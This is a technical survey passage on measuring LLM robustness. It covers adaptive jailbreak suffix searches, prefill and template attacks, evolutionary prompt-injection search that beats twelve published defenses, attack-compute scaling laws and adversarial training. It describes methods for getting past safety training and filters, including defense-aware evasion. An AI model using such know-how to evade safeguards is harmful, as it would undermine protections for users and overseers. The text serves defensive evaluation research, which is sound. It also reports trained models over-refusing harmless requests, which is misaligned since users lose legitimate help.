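### A model that was ready for suffixes

R2D2 had an even more specific strength. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, attacked it and many other models with a hand-written template and a very simple suffix search. They wrote one template per model or group of models, not one per request. The search works as follows:

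1. Add a suffix of 25 tokens to the request inside the template.
2. Replace a few neighboring tokens at a random position.
3. Keep the change if it makes the model more likely to begin with a chosen word, such as "Sure".
4. Repeat up to 10,000 times, and start again if necessary.

The search needs no gradients. For some models, the researchers started it from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request. They tested 50 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4, acting as the judge, gave the reply the highest score.

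On the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, the template alone never worked. Adding a suffix found by search raised the success rate to 50%, and starting the search from borrowed suffixes raised it to 100%, compared with 54% for ordinary GCG. But the successful prompts also contained the long template, so they don't show that a suffix alone would have been enough.

The same method did badly on R2D2, where the standard template succeeded on 8% of requests by itself and 12% with a searched suffix. The researchers reasoned that R2D2 had learned to refuse one particular structure, a plain request followed by a suffix, so they wrote a new template that included an example of a harmful answer for the model to imitate. It succeeded on 90% of requests without a suffix search and 100% with one.

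The final attack on R2D2 used a searched suffix, but only about five of the 50 requests needed it. A search that broke Llama-2 every time had added almost nothing to the standard template's success rate on R2D2. Training against GCG probably made working suffixes rarer or harder to find but left the model open to other prompts. R2D2's low GCG score was misleading mainly because people took it as a measure of general robustness.

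The attacker's access to the model can matter just as much. Andriushchenko and colleagues optimized suffixes on GPT-4, but none worked on Claude 3 Opus. When they used a feature that let customers write the start of Claude's reply, they succeeded on every request.

### Twelve defenses

Nasr and colleagues made the broadest attempt to break published defenses. They tested 12, using the attacks they thought most likely to work against each one. The attacks came from four families: gradient-based suffix search, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human testers. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defenses, but Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of them.

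Three of the defenses rely on prompts. Spotlighting marks which parts of the text are trusted, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted text, and RPO adds a prompt optimized to prevent jailbreaks. Another three, including circuit breakers and Meta-SecAlign, retrain the model. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate filters. The remaining two, Data Sentinel and MELON, depend on a secret test that the attacker supposedly can't anticipate.

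They tested eight of these on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. In each scenario, an AI agent works on an ordinary task, such as looking up who is attending a meeting, and comes across planted text with instructions to do something else. The evolutionary search keeps a collection of planted texts and uses a language model to improve them, based on the agent's responses and scores from another model. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario. The table compares it with a fixed attack prompt from the benchmark.

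| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed prompt | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed prompt never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense, but the search succeeded in three quarters of the same scenarios. A tester who used only the fixed prompt would have concluded that the model needed no defense.

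The headline figure of "above 90%" depends on the model. On GPT-5 Mini, the search's success rate never exceeded 81%. The researchers believe a larger budget would raise these rates, for example by running several searches in parallel, but they didn't test this. PIGuard was the most resistant defense on Gemini, but Gemini completed 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without it.

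Meta-SecAlign was the eighth defense tested on AgentDojo. Its designers had reported an attack success rate of 2%, and the fixed prompt reached 5% in the re-test. The search reached 96%, compared with 100% against Llama 3.3, the model that Meta-SecAlign is based on. Successful searches typically took 37 queries against Meta-SecAlign and 14 against Llama 3.3, so the training slowed attackers somewhat but prevented very few attacks.

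Attacks can succeed more often when they use knowledge of how a defense works, as tests of the defense MELON showed. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If both runs lead to the same action, MELON attributes it to planted text. Without any information about this method, the search succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3, because some planted texts happened to work only in the first run. When the researchers added a description of MELON to the search, it produced texts that had different effects in the two runs, and the rate rose to 95%.

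### Human testers as a check on the search

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 participants tried to plant instructions in the same kind of scenario. The contest and the automated search both covered 29 combinations of task, model and defense. For each combination, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded on 20 (69%).

This works as a known-answer test because humans succeeded on all 29, which proves that each had a solution. The search missed nine, so its detection power was 69%. Under the formula for updating on a failed attack, a tester who starts at even odds and sees an attack with that power fail should be 76% confident that no working input exists. That is much higher than the 53% for ARCA on the GPT-2 problems, but it still leaves about a one in four chance that the attack missed a working input.

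The comparison favors the humans in one way, because it sets hundreds of people against a single run of the search. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Several independent runs of the search would probably have narrowed the gap.

The humans' successes also don't mean that the search was bad at optimizing, because people can think of an entirely different story to tell the agent, while a search tends to refine existing ones. Nasr and colleagues noticed that their search often stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, long before it reached the query limit.

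### Whether the next defense will fall too

One could argue from these results that the next defense will also fall to adaptive attacks, since previous defenses looked strong and then fell. The rule of succession estimates how likely this is. For someone who starts with no idea how often defenses fall and then sees n out of n fall, the probability that the next one falls is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 12 out of 12, that is 93%.

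The calculation treats the 12 defenses as independent, which they aren't. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard, for example, are all small classifiers trained on known attacks, and a weakness in one is likely to affect the others. If the 12 defenses rely on only four separate ideas, the same calculation gives 83%.

The choice of defenses matters more. Researchers tend to re-test defenses that are well known and easy to run, and they have more reason to publish when they succeed. Suppose attackers tried 20 defenses, broke 12 and published only those. The record would show 12 out of 12, but the rule applied to all 20 would give 59%. Nasr and colleagues don't appear to have hidden failures, since they reported their weaker results on PIGuard and GPT-5 Mini. But they left out one class of defenses because their attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios. In those systems, such as CaMeL,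 the agent decides what actions to take before it reads any untrusted text, so planted text can't add a new one. Nasr and colleagues point out that this works only for some tasks and makes agents less useful, but leaving these systems out meant that the sample lacked the defenses that seemed most likely to survive.

Defenses for image classifiers have a more mixed record, since two of the nine that Athalye and colleagues re-examined largely held up. Both had trained the classifier on adversarial images. Nasr and colleagues similarly conclude that training helps when the attack runs inside the training loop, and only against the kind of attack used there. R2D2 fits that description fairly well.

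Erase-and-check's guarantee against short suffixes is proven, so it holds no matter how many other defenses are broken. The past failures of other defenses are most convincing as evidence against a defense whose only support is that known attacks failed to break it.

Nasr and colleagues' argument is about adversarial prompts in general, much more than about suffixes. They ran GCG against only one of the 12 defenses, RPO, where it succeeded 96% of the time, slightly less often than reinforcement learning. Most of the successful inputs against the other defenses were readable text, such as a made-up company policy or a note from a meeting organizer. These inputs show that the original tests covered too few kinds of prompt, but not that a suffix search had missed a working suffix. The REINFORCE attack provides separate evidence of missed suffixes for circuit breakers, and *Claudini* does so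 for Meta-SecAlign, which its suffixes broke in every test case.

Defenders of the argument can rightly reply that a system that accepts any text is robust only if it withstands any text, and a single harmful response to a fake company policy shows that it doesn't. Anyone who deploys a chatbot should therefore take little comfort in its resistance to suffixes in particular. The reply fails only if someone uses these results to conclude that successful suffixes must also exist.

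A similar disagreement arose in the comments on *Breaking Circuit Breakers*. The paper got past circuit breakers by targeting a different opening for the model's reply, the fourth one tried, and called this a moderate vulnerability. One commenter objected that the attack had been tuned on a single request, and argued that a defense should be judged by how much harder it makes the attacker's job. If circuit breakers made attackers run GCG four times as often per success, the commenter would count that as a very strong result. One of the authors replied that a single case can be informative because robustness is about the worst case. Both can be right, since one counterexample refutes true robustness but is little help in predicting how long the next attack will take. Another commenter noted that a jailbreaker had broken Cygnet within three hours.

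We also can't rank the defenses by their published attack success rates. The 100% for circuit breakers comes from harmful requests and the 71% for PIGuard from planted instructions, and Nasr and colleagues warn that such numbers aren't comparable. The same defense can also behave differently on two models. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), paraphrasing each prompt before the model processed it cut the success rate from 45% to 5% on Llama 3.1, but on Mistral the rate was 60% with paraphrasing and 50% without. The test used a set of simple rules to judge success, and the paper calls the figures provisional, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to the judge alone.

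A defense can also resist attacks individually but fail when they are combined. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) re-tested SAGE, a defense reported to block 99% of jailbreaks, using a combined attack. SAGE resisted each component separately but not the combination.

### Defenses that have held so far

In 2026, designers increasingly ran adaptive attacks on their own defenses before publishing. JBShield shows why outsiders still need to attack them too. It examines a model's internal states for two signals, one for harmful content and one for jailbreaking, and flags a prompt only if both are strong. Its designers tested it against a version of GCG designed to manipulate these signals, and reported that the attack had a 0% success rate.

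Derya and Sunar saw that an attacker has to suppress only one of the two signals. They changed GCG's objective to weaken both the model's tendency to refuse and the signal for harmful content, and ignored the jailbreak signal. Simple variants didn't work reliably, and the final attack took three successive designs. Across five settings on Llama-3, it succeeded 46.2% of the time on average and 53.4% at best. Against a fuller version of JBShield, which also corrects the model's internal states, it succeeded up to 30.7% of the time. The attack used optimized suffixes, as the original test did, so in this case the original 0% was due to a search with the wrong objective.

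Derya and Sunar then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). Arditi and colleagues had found that a single direction in a model's internal states largely controls refusal, and that GCG suffixes work by suppressing it. RTV takes 15 measurements along this direction, at several layers and positions, and flags any prompt whose pattern is unlike those of ordinary harmless and harmful requests. A suffix that suppresses refusal also disturbs this pattern, so an attacker's goal of suppressing refusal conflicts with the goal of avoiding detection. The best attack Derya and Sunar could design with full knowledge of RTV succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation.

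Other designers report similar results:

- *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) tests a detector on Llama-2 with three versions of GCG that try to evade it. At most 19% of attempts both jailbroke the model and escaped detection, compared with an average of 74% for adaptive attacks on earlier defenses.
- *DoubtProbe* (2026) uses three attackers that can revise their prompts after seeing how the defense responds. The least successful, which mutates existing jailbreaks, got through 4% of the time. The paper concedes that stronger searches can still find weaknesses.
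- *SelfGrader* (2026) reports stable protection on Llama-3 against several adaptive attacks, including a random search aimed at the safeguard itself. In the same tests, PromptGuard let through 93% of the prompts from TAP.

These are better tests than a list of old jailbreaks. The 74% is particularly useful because it shows that adaptive attacks of this kind can find suffixes that escape a weak detector. But all three attacks were versions of GCG, and other optimizers have beaten GCG by a wide margin on Llama-2. Derya and Sunar also attacked RTV only with suffixes, so the 7% doesn't measure how well it would resist a human tester chatting with the model for half an hour.

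In all four cases, the people who designed the defense also chose and ran the attacks. The designers of circuit breakers had done the same in 2024, using an embedding attack that they considered stronger than anything a real attacker could use. It succeeded 9.6% of the time on Llama-3, and other researchers raised its success rate to 100% with three changes.

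## How success grows with attack compute, and what a flat curve means

An attack success rate, such as the original 9.6% for embedding attacks on circuit breakers, describes one attack at one budget. Plotting success against compute shows whether the rate was still rising when the attack stopped. The curve must go flat once the attack has found an adversarial prompt for every request that has one, but it can also go flat because the search gets stuck before finding them all.

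### Risk-compute curves

Ehghaghi and colleagues define the risk at λ steps as the share of trials in which the attack succeeds within λ steps. They also calculate how many FLOPs the average trial has used by then, counting the target model, the gradients, any attacking model and the judge. A trial stops at its first success and uses no more compute. Plotting risk against average compute as λ increases gives the risk-compute curve, and the compute to 50% risk is

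C₅₀ = the smallest average compute at which risk ≥ 0.5

Suppose an attack targets ten requests, and each step takes 20 TFLOPs per request (one TFLOP is 10¹² operations). The attack succeeds on two requests at the first step and three more at the second, so risk is 20% after one step and 50% after two. By then, it has used 20 TFLOPs on each of two requests and 40 on each of the other eight, so C₅₀ is the average, 36 TFLOPs. If the curve never reaches 50%, C₅₀ is infinite.

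Suppose 30% of requests have no adversarial prompt of the allowed kind. Every attack's curve then stays at or below 70%, whatever the optimizer, objective or starting point. A weak search may also level off at 70%, and its curve alone would look the same, but some change of method or a fresh start should raise it.

### Ten steps of GCG

Ehghaghi and colleagues compared GCG, PAIR and a simple template attack called JailBroken on ten models. JailBroken picks at random from eight ways of disguising a request, such as a role-play or an encoding. These are the results for three sizes of Qwen2.5 on 200 HarmBench requests:

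| Model size | GCG, compute to 50% | GCG, success in 10 steps | Templates, compute to 50% | Templates, success in 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 20 TFLOPs | 99% | 8.2 TFLOPs | 99% |
| 3B | 174 TFLOPs | 81% | 13.4 TFLOPs | 98% |
| 7B | 400 TFLOPs | 73% | 22.8 TFLOPs | 94% |

From the smallest model to the largest, the compute needed for 50% success rose 20-fold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for templates. The paper concludes that larger size protects models well against attacks that need a lot of compute but poorly against those that need little.

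The GCG ratio partly reflects the difference in model size. The largest model is about 15 times the size of the smallest, so each run of it takes about 15 times as much compute, and GCG's total would have risen a lot even if both models had needed the same number of steps. The template ratio understates the increase, because it includes a judge with 8 billion parameters that takes about the same compute whatever the target. The judge accounts for most of the compute on the smallest model, and a real attacker could read the replies instead.

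The attacks also had a small compute budget. Each ran for at most 10 steps, and GCG tested 128 candidates per step, for a total of 1,280, compared with 256,000 over 500 steps in a standard GCG run. Each step changes one token, so after ten steps at least half of the 20-token suffix is still the initial exclamation marks. By the paper's cost formula, one step on the 7-billion-parameter model takes around 200 TFLOPs, so GCG reached 50% success on that model after about two steps. Many of those requests probably needed hardly any suffix to succeed.

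An infinite C₅₀ therefore means only that GCG didn't reach 50% success within ten steps. This happened with one version of Tulu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning on example dialogues, GCG succeeded 31% of the time, so C₅₀ was infinite. After the next stage, which trained the model on people's preferences, GCG succeeded 52% of the time and C₅₀ was 521 TFLOPs. C₅₀ became finite because the success rate crossed 50%, which is an arbitrary threshold. Templates also succeeded more often after each stage, rising from 50% to 67% and then 90%, so the later training did weaken the model's refusals.

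Training Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning to refuse harmful requests made it more resistant to PAIR but more vulnerable to GCG. PAIR's success rate fell from 98% to 75%, and that of templates barely changed, from 86% to 83%. GCG's success rate rose from 36% to 67%, and from 28% to 63% on a second, partly overlapping set of requests.

Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the natural-language prompts used in safety training and GCG's suffixes, which look nothing like them. That would explain why the training didn't help against GCG, but not why it made the model easier to break. The result also covers only very short attacks. After 500 steps, the two versions might be equally easy to break, or their order might reverse. The order did reverse under PAIR, where the original version was harder to break at low budgets and easier at high ones.

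### Doubling the compute on both sides

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, covered a much wider range of model sizes, including Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They mostly attacked classifiers, which answer with a label such as "spam", so no judge is needed to decide whether an attack succeeded. GCG optimized a separate ten-token suffix for each input.

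Size alone did not reliably protect models. On movie reviews, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and size made no difference when the task was to compare the lengths of two words.

Attack compute had a much steadier effect. Success rose smoothly with compute on every model, and the researchers fitted it with a straight line:

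log₁₀(r / (1 − r)) = a log₁₀(C) + b

Here r is the success rate, C is the compute, and a and b are constants. The fraction r/(1 − r) is the odds of success. If a were 0.5, quadrupling the compute would double the odds, raising a 10% success rate to 18%.

This line has no ceiling, so with enough compute r approaches 100%. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (2026), instead fit the success of four kinds of jailbreak with a saturating exponential. Such a curve typically has the form

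r = A (1 − e^(−C/c))

where A is a ceiling that may be below 100%, and c sets how quickly the curve approaches it. Over a limited range of compute, both formulas may fit the same points well. They differ on whether the remaining requests would fall to a larger budget, so a good fit to either one can't answer that question.

Howe and colleagues also trained their classifiers to resist GCG. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 attacked examples to a pool, and trained on a mixture of these and ordinary examples. Five rounds cut GCG's success rate from over 90% to under 20% on several tasks. On the spam task, GCG's success rate against Pythia fell from 50% to under 10% with the same attack compute. That training took only about ten times as much compute as the attack used on a single email.

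Success against the trained models still rose smoothly with attack compute. For every email where the attack succeeded only with a larger budget, a working suffix existed that the search missed with the smaller one, so at least some of the added resistance came from suffixes becoming harder to find.

To see who gains when both sides use more compute, Howe and colleagues measured how much attack compute it took to reach a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. They plotted attack compute against training compute on logarithmic scales. A slope of 1 would mean that doubling the training compute forces the attacker to double the attack compute. For Pythia on spam, the slope was below 1 at every model size. With a slope of 0.5, for example, doubling the training compute would force the attacker to use only 1.4 times as much compute.

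At a fixed model size, then, the attacker gains if both sides keep doubling their compute. But the lines for larger models lay higher, so the same training gave them more protection, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage by also enlarging their models. This assumes that the trend continues beyond the sizes they tested. The comparison is also between the defender's total training compute and the attacker's compute for one email, so which side uses more overall depends on how many emails the attacker wants to get through.

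The protection was narrower than these curves suggest. On the spam task, training against suffixes helped larger models resist adversarial tokens inserted near the end of the text, but no model reliably resisted tokens placed at the beginning.

### Power laws for repeated tries

Best-of-N, the attack by Hughes and colleagues that repeatedly scrambles a request's letters, involves no optimization, so its compute is simply proportional to the number of tries, N. For most of the models they tested, success roughly followed a power law:

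−log(ASR) = a N^(−b)

With b = 0.3, ten times as many tries would halve the left-hand side. An attack that succeeded on 25% of requests after 10 tries would reach 50% after 100, 71% after 1,000 and 84% after 10,000. Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, so the curve can seem to plateau on an ordinary plot even though the formula approaches 100%.

Hughes and colleagues fitted the law to the first 1,000 tries and used it to predict the success rate after 10,000. For text, the predictions were off by 4.4 percentage points on average, and they tended to be too low for models that the attack eventually broke on most requests.

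The curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 flattened at large N because of the grading. The attack stopped trying a request once the automated judge reported a success. When people later rejected some of those successes, the requests counted as failures, even though the attack had tries left.

### What ten thousand failures rule out

Suppose 10,000 tries at one request all fail. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^10,000. That chance is 5% when p is about 0.03%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that p is below that. After N straight failures, the upper limit on p is about 3/N.

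This gives only limited assurance that further tries would fail. If p were at the limit, another 10,000 tries would have a 95% chance of at least one success. If every value of p had seemed equally likely beforehand, that chance would be about 50%.

The limit also depends on the judge's accuracy and on whether the tries are independent. If the judge misses half of the harmful replies, the limit doubles to 0.06%. *Depth, Not Breadth* points out that N tries are different only if the prompt, the model or the defense involves some randomness. It recommends counting the distinct replies to each request and dividing by N, which gave values between 0.97 and 1.00 in its main experiments. If a tester sends each of 100 different prompts 100 times to a model with no randomness, the 10,000 failures count as only 100 and the limit rises to 3%. The limit doesn't apply to GCG's 256,000 queries, because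 GCG chooses each batch based on the results of earlier ones.

Most importantly, p is the success rate for the kind of prompt the tester sampled. Hughes and colleagues sent Claude 3.5 Sonnet images of harmful requests in white letters on a black background. None of the 79,500 attempts (500 for each of 159 requests) got a harmful reply, so the average success rate for such images is below 0.004% with 95% confidence. Yet when the researchers randomly varied the font, colors, size and position, they got harmful replies to 33% of the requests within 7,200 tries each. Similarly, 10,000 failures with scrambled letters put no upper bound on an optimized suffix's success rate.

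### Easy and hard requests

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, noticed a puzzle in the Best-of-N data from Hughes and colleagues. If each try at a request succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N tries fail is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially as N grows. The failure rate did shrink this way for individual requests, but the average over all requests followed a power law, which shrinks far more slowly.

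This happens because requests differ in difficulty. The easy ones are broken quickly, and after that the average depends on the hard ones. For example, suppose each try succeeds with a chance of 1 in 10 for half of the requests, 1 in 100 for a quarter, 1 in 1,000 for an eighth, and so on. Each tenfold increase in tries then roughly halves the share of unbroken requests, which is a power law with b = 0.3.

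The table shows the share of requests broken in this mixture and in two variations. A fifth of the requests are unbreakable in the first variation, and that same fifth have a success rate of 1 in 10 million in the second.

| Tries per request | Original mixture | A fifth unbreakable | A fifth at 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 28% | 28% |
| 100 | 67% | 54% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 67% | 67% |
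| 10,000 | 92% | 73% | 73% |
| 100 million | 99.5% | 79.6% | 99.6% |

The unbreakable requests produce a plateau at 80%. But the last two columns are the same up to 10,000 tries, so an experiment of that size couldn't distinguish requests that never break from requests that break once in 10 million tries.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of requests with success rate p is proportional to p^(b − 1) for small p. The power law therefore depends on the requests with the lowest success rates, which are the hardest to measure. With 10,000 tries per request, a tester can count the requests whose success rate seems to be below 1 in 10,000 but can't tell how far below.

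To forecast success at larger budgets, they fit a smooth distribution to the measured rates and match the number of requests in that lowest group. In tests on simulated data, this estimated b as accurately as fitting the curve directly, with 100 to 10,000 times less compute. However, such a distribution puts no requests at a rate of exactly zero, so the forecast is eventual success on every request, even if some are unbreakable.

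### Whether the exponent stays fixed

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that there is a power law with a fixed exponent. On the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two tries to over 2 after hundreds of tries. Biroli assumes instead that the logarithms of the requests' success rates roughly follow a bell curve. This implies fewer extremely hard requests than a power law does, so the attack runs out of unbroken requests sooner.

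Biroli fitted this model to at most 100 variations of each request and predicted the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000. The predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.2, compared with 1.7 to 2 for the earlier model by Feng and colleagues. Most of these tests added random noise to the model's embeddings, which a user can't do by typing, but a test that altered characters instead supported the same general pattern.

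Biroli treats the requests that never broke as censored, meaning that their success rate is unknown but probably below some limit. Similarly, researchers know only a minimum survival time for patients who are still alive when a medical study ends. Leaving these requests out would make a model look weaker than it is. For Llama 3.1, it would raise the typical success rate per try from about 6% to 13%. Under stricter judging, up to 43 of 400 requests to the Qwen models never broke. Biroli's formula gives every request a success rate above zero, so its good fit shows that the data can be explained without unbreakable requests, but it doesn't rule them out.

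Curves can also bend upwards for reasons that have little to do with the model. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) reports that success grows slowly with the number of samples, like a power law, but exponentially once the attacker adds adversarial text to the prompt. This could happen if the added text makes the hardest requests much easier.

Biroli suggests that the size of the test set can produce the same change. Any finite set has one hardest request, and once the attack has succeeded on all the others, the average failure rate shrinks exponentially, as it does for a single request. With 400 requests, the exponential decline began after about 100 tries on the smaller Qwen model. But the judge in that test was very lenient, and a human check found that only 14% of the replies it flagged were harmful. Biroli's model predicts that with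 a stricter judge, the change would begin after about 20,000 tries.

### Why a search stops improving

A curve for random tries levels off when the remaining requests are extremely hard or impossible for that kind of prompt. The curve for an optimized attack can also level off for other reasons. For example, GCG can get stuck in a local minimum, where running more steps wouldn't help but starting from a new suffix might.

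Ehghaghi and colleagues ran each attack with ten random seeds and averaged the success rates, which gave GCG 36% on Qwen3-4B. An attacker could instead run all ten seeds and keep any success. As with ARCA on the GPT-2 problems, the average doesn't show whether different runs broke different requests, so the ten runs together may have broken anywhere from 36% of the requests to nearly all of them.

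A poor objective can also flatten the curve, even while the token-forcing loss continues to fall. In attacks such as PAIR, the limit may be the model that writes the prompts. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* covers more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models and reports that success drops sharply when the target is more capable than the attacker. A curve that is flat with a weak attacking model may therefore rise again with a stronger one.

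Ehghaghi and colleagues optimized suffixes on one model and tried them on Qwen3-8B. Success rose over the first few steps and then leveled off at 15%. The source model is Qwen2.5-0.5B in the results section but a version of Tulu 3 in the description of the setup. The researchers conclude that the quality of the suffixes and the robustness of the target, rather than compute, limit the success rate.

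The experiment can't separate those two causes. If the source was the small Qwen model, GCG broke it on nearly every request within ten steps. A search that stops at its first success on the source won't improve the suffix any further for the target. The 15% plateau helps estimate what an attacker without the target's weights could do with this method, but not how many requests have a working suffix.

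Each of these causes has a control that could rule it out:

| Possible cause of a plateau | Control | Result that would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Local minima | Restart from many different suffixes and count a success in any run | More requests fall |
| Weak optimizer | Try other algorithms with equal compute, and run known-answer tests on the same model | Other algorithms succeed, or the attack misses known solutions |
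| Poor objective | Track the loss, and reward any harmful reply | The loss falls while success stays flat, or the new objective works |
| Borrowed suffixes | Continue the search on the target itself | Success rises |
| Weak attacking model | Use a more capable one | Success rises |
| Errors by the judge | Have people check the replies, and resume searches that stopped at a false alarm | The curve changes after checking |

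Restarts and new objectives also give the judge more chances to count a failed attack as a success, so people should check the additional successes too. Trying other kinds of prompts is worthwhile, but a successful role-play prompt doesn't show that the suffix search missed a working suffix.

When several attacks have leveled off, the overlap between their successes gives a rough estimate of how many breakable requests they all missed, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one attack breaks 40 of 100 requests, a second breaks 30, and 20 of these are the same. The second attack broke half of the requests that the first broke. If it also broke half of all the breakable requests, there are 60 in total. The two attacks together broke 50, so about ten more would have adversarial prompts that neither attack found.

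The estimate assumes that the two attacks succeed independently, but they probably tend to succeed on the same easy requests. Hughes and colleagues found that requests that took the most tries on one model usually took the most on others too, with rank correlations of 0.6 to 0.8 between most models. Shared difficulty increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low, so the real number of breakable requests in this example would probably be above 60.

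## Evidence that some models have become harder to break

A truly hardened model would also produce a flat curve, and some models probably are harder to break than their predecessors. The evidence is strongest for adversarial training, in which a model is trained on attacks against itself. The two image defenses that largely withstood the attacks of Athalye and colleagues both used it. Researchers have since reduced the compute it requires enough to use it on language models, and the resulting models resist white-box attacks they were not trained on.

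Deployed systems seem to be improving too. Some of the newest systems follow planted instructions less often than their predecessors did on the same test. Government experts took ten minutes to defeat one system's safeguards, but more than seven hours to defeat those of another system released six months later.

### The model and the filters around it

Companies can protect a chatbot by training the model's weights or by adding separate classifiers that block harmful prompts and replies. Only the weights determine whether the model itself has adversarial prompts, so a suffix that a classifier blocks may still work on the model.

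Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 have the same weights, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. If Fable blocks a request that Mythos answers, the difference can't be due to the weights.

Filters can also catch harmless requests, as Anthropic acknowledged of Fable 5's safeguards in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). When Anthropic launched the model in June 2026, these safeguards passed queries on some topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company said that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

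### Training against shifted embeddings

R2D2, the model trained against GCG, took a lot of compute because its developers had to keep searching for new suffixes during training. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, attacked the embeddings instead, which cut the compute for the whole training run by a factor of at least 299. Their first method, CAT, works as follows:

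1. Take a harmful request and shift its embeddings in ten gradient steps, so that a chosen harmful reply becomes more likely. Each embedding may move only a short way, between 5% and 30% of the average length of an embedding, depending on the model.
2. Adjust the weights so that, on the shifted request, the model is more likely to reply "Sorry, I can't do that" and less likely to give the harmful reply.
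3. Train on ordinary conversations as well, seven for each harmful request, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

The second step lowers the loss

L = −log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ)

where x is the request, δ is the shift, y is the refusal and ŷ is the harmful reply.

Their other method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations because it has a built-in stopping point. It minimizes (h − 1/(2β))², where h is the logarithm of the factor by which training has raised the odds of refusing rather than giving the harmful reply. With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2, which corresponds to multiplying those odds by about 7.4, and CAPO penalizes any further increase.

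Xhonneux and colleagues then tested the models with three attacks that they hadn't used in training: GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm. The table gives the attacks' success rates on 40 HarmBench requests before and after training, and the share of 40 harmless requests that each model answered.

| Model and method | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
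|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 25% → 0% | 12.5% → 0% | 40% → 0% | 97.5% → 90% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% | 97.5% → 65% |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 70% → 17.5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 12.5% | 100% → 100% |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama-2 7B, CAT | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 97.5% → 95% |

Training in continuous space therefore lowered the success rate of token attacks. The shifts caused this drop, since training Gemma the same way without them lowered GCG's success rate by only 2.5 percentage points. The training protected much less reliably against PAIR's rewritten requests.

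These results also pass a check for faulty attacks. When Xhonneux and colleagues let their attack change the embeddings without limit, it drove the loss to zero on every model, so the training evidently hadn't just hidden the gradient. The same check should have raised doubts about circuit breakers.

### How far the protection extends

Such small shifts rarely reach the embedding of another token, so it isn't obvious why they should protect a model against suffixes. Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, but their p-value of 0.0075 implies that they compared only four models.

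Later researchers have tried to explain the effect. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyzes it mathematically in simplified transformers that solve linear regression problems, then tests an improved training method on six real models with six attacks. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related 2025 finding by Fu and colleagues that training against suffixes of one length protects against much longer ones. The protected length grows with the square of the training length. *MixAT* (2025) combines embedding attacks with some attacks on real tokens, and takes about as long to run as CAT.

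The original tests don't rule out that stronger attacks would succeed. They used only 40 requests, so zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. Xhonneux and colleagues also tried the template attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues, and its success rate on Phi-3-mini fell from 100% to zero. But they used the published commands, and this attack had needed a new template to break R2D2 reliably.

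The training also led models to refuse harmless requests, some more often than others. Phi-3-mini answered 65% of harmless requests after CAT, and R2D2 answered 42.5%. Xhonneux and colleagues had written these requests as commands, like the harmful ones in the training data, and R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but agreed when asked politely. Of 5,700 exam questions, R2D2 refused 308, a related model trained with CAT refused 217, and the other models the team trained refused at most 20.

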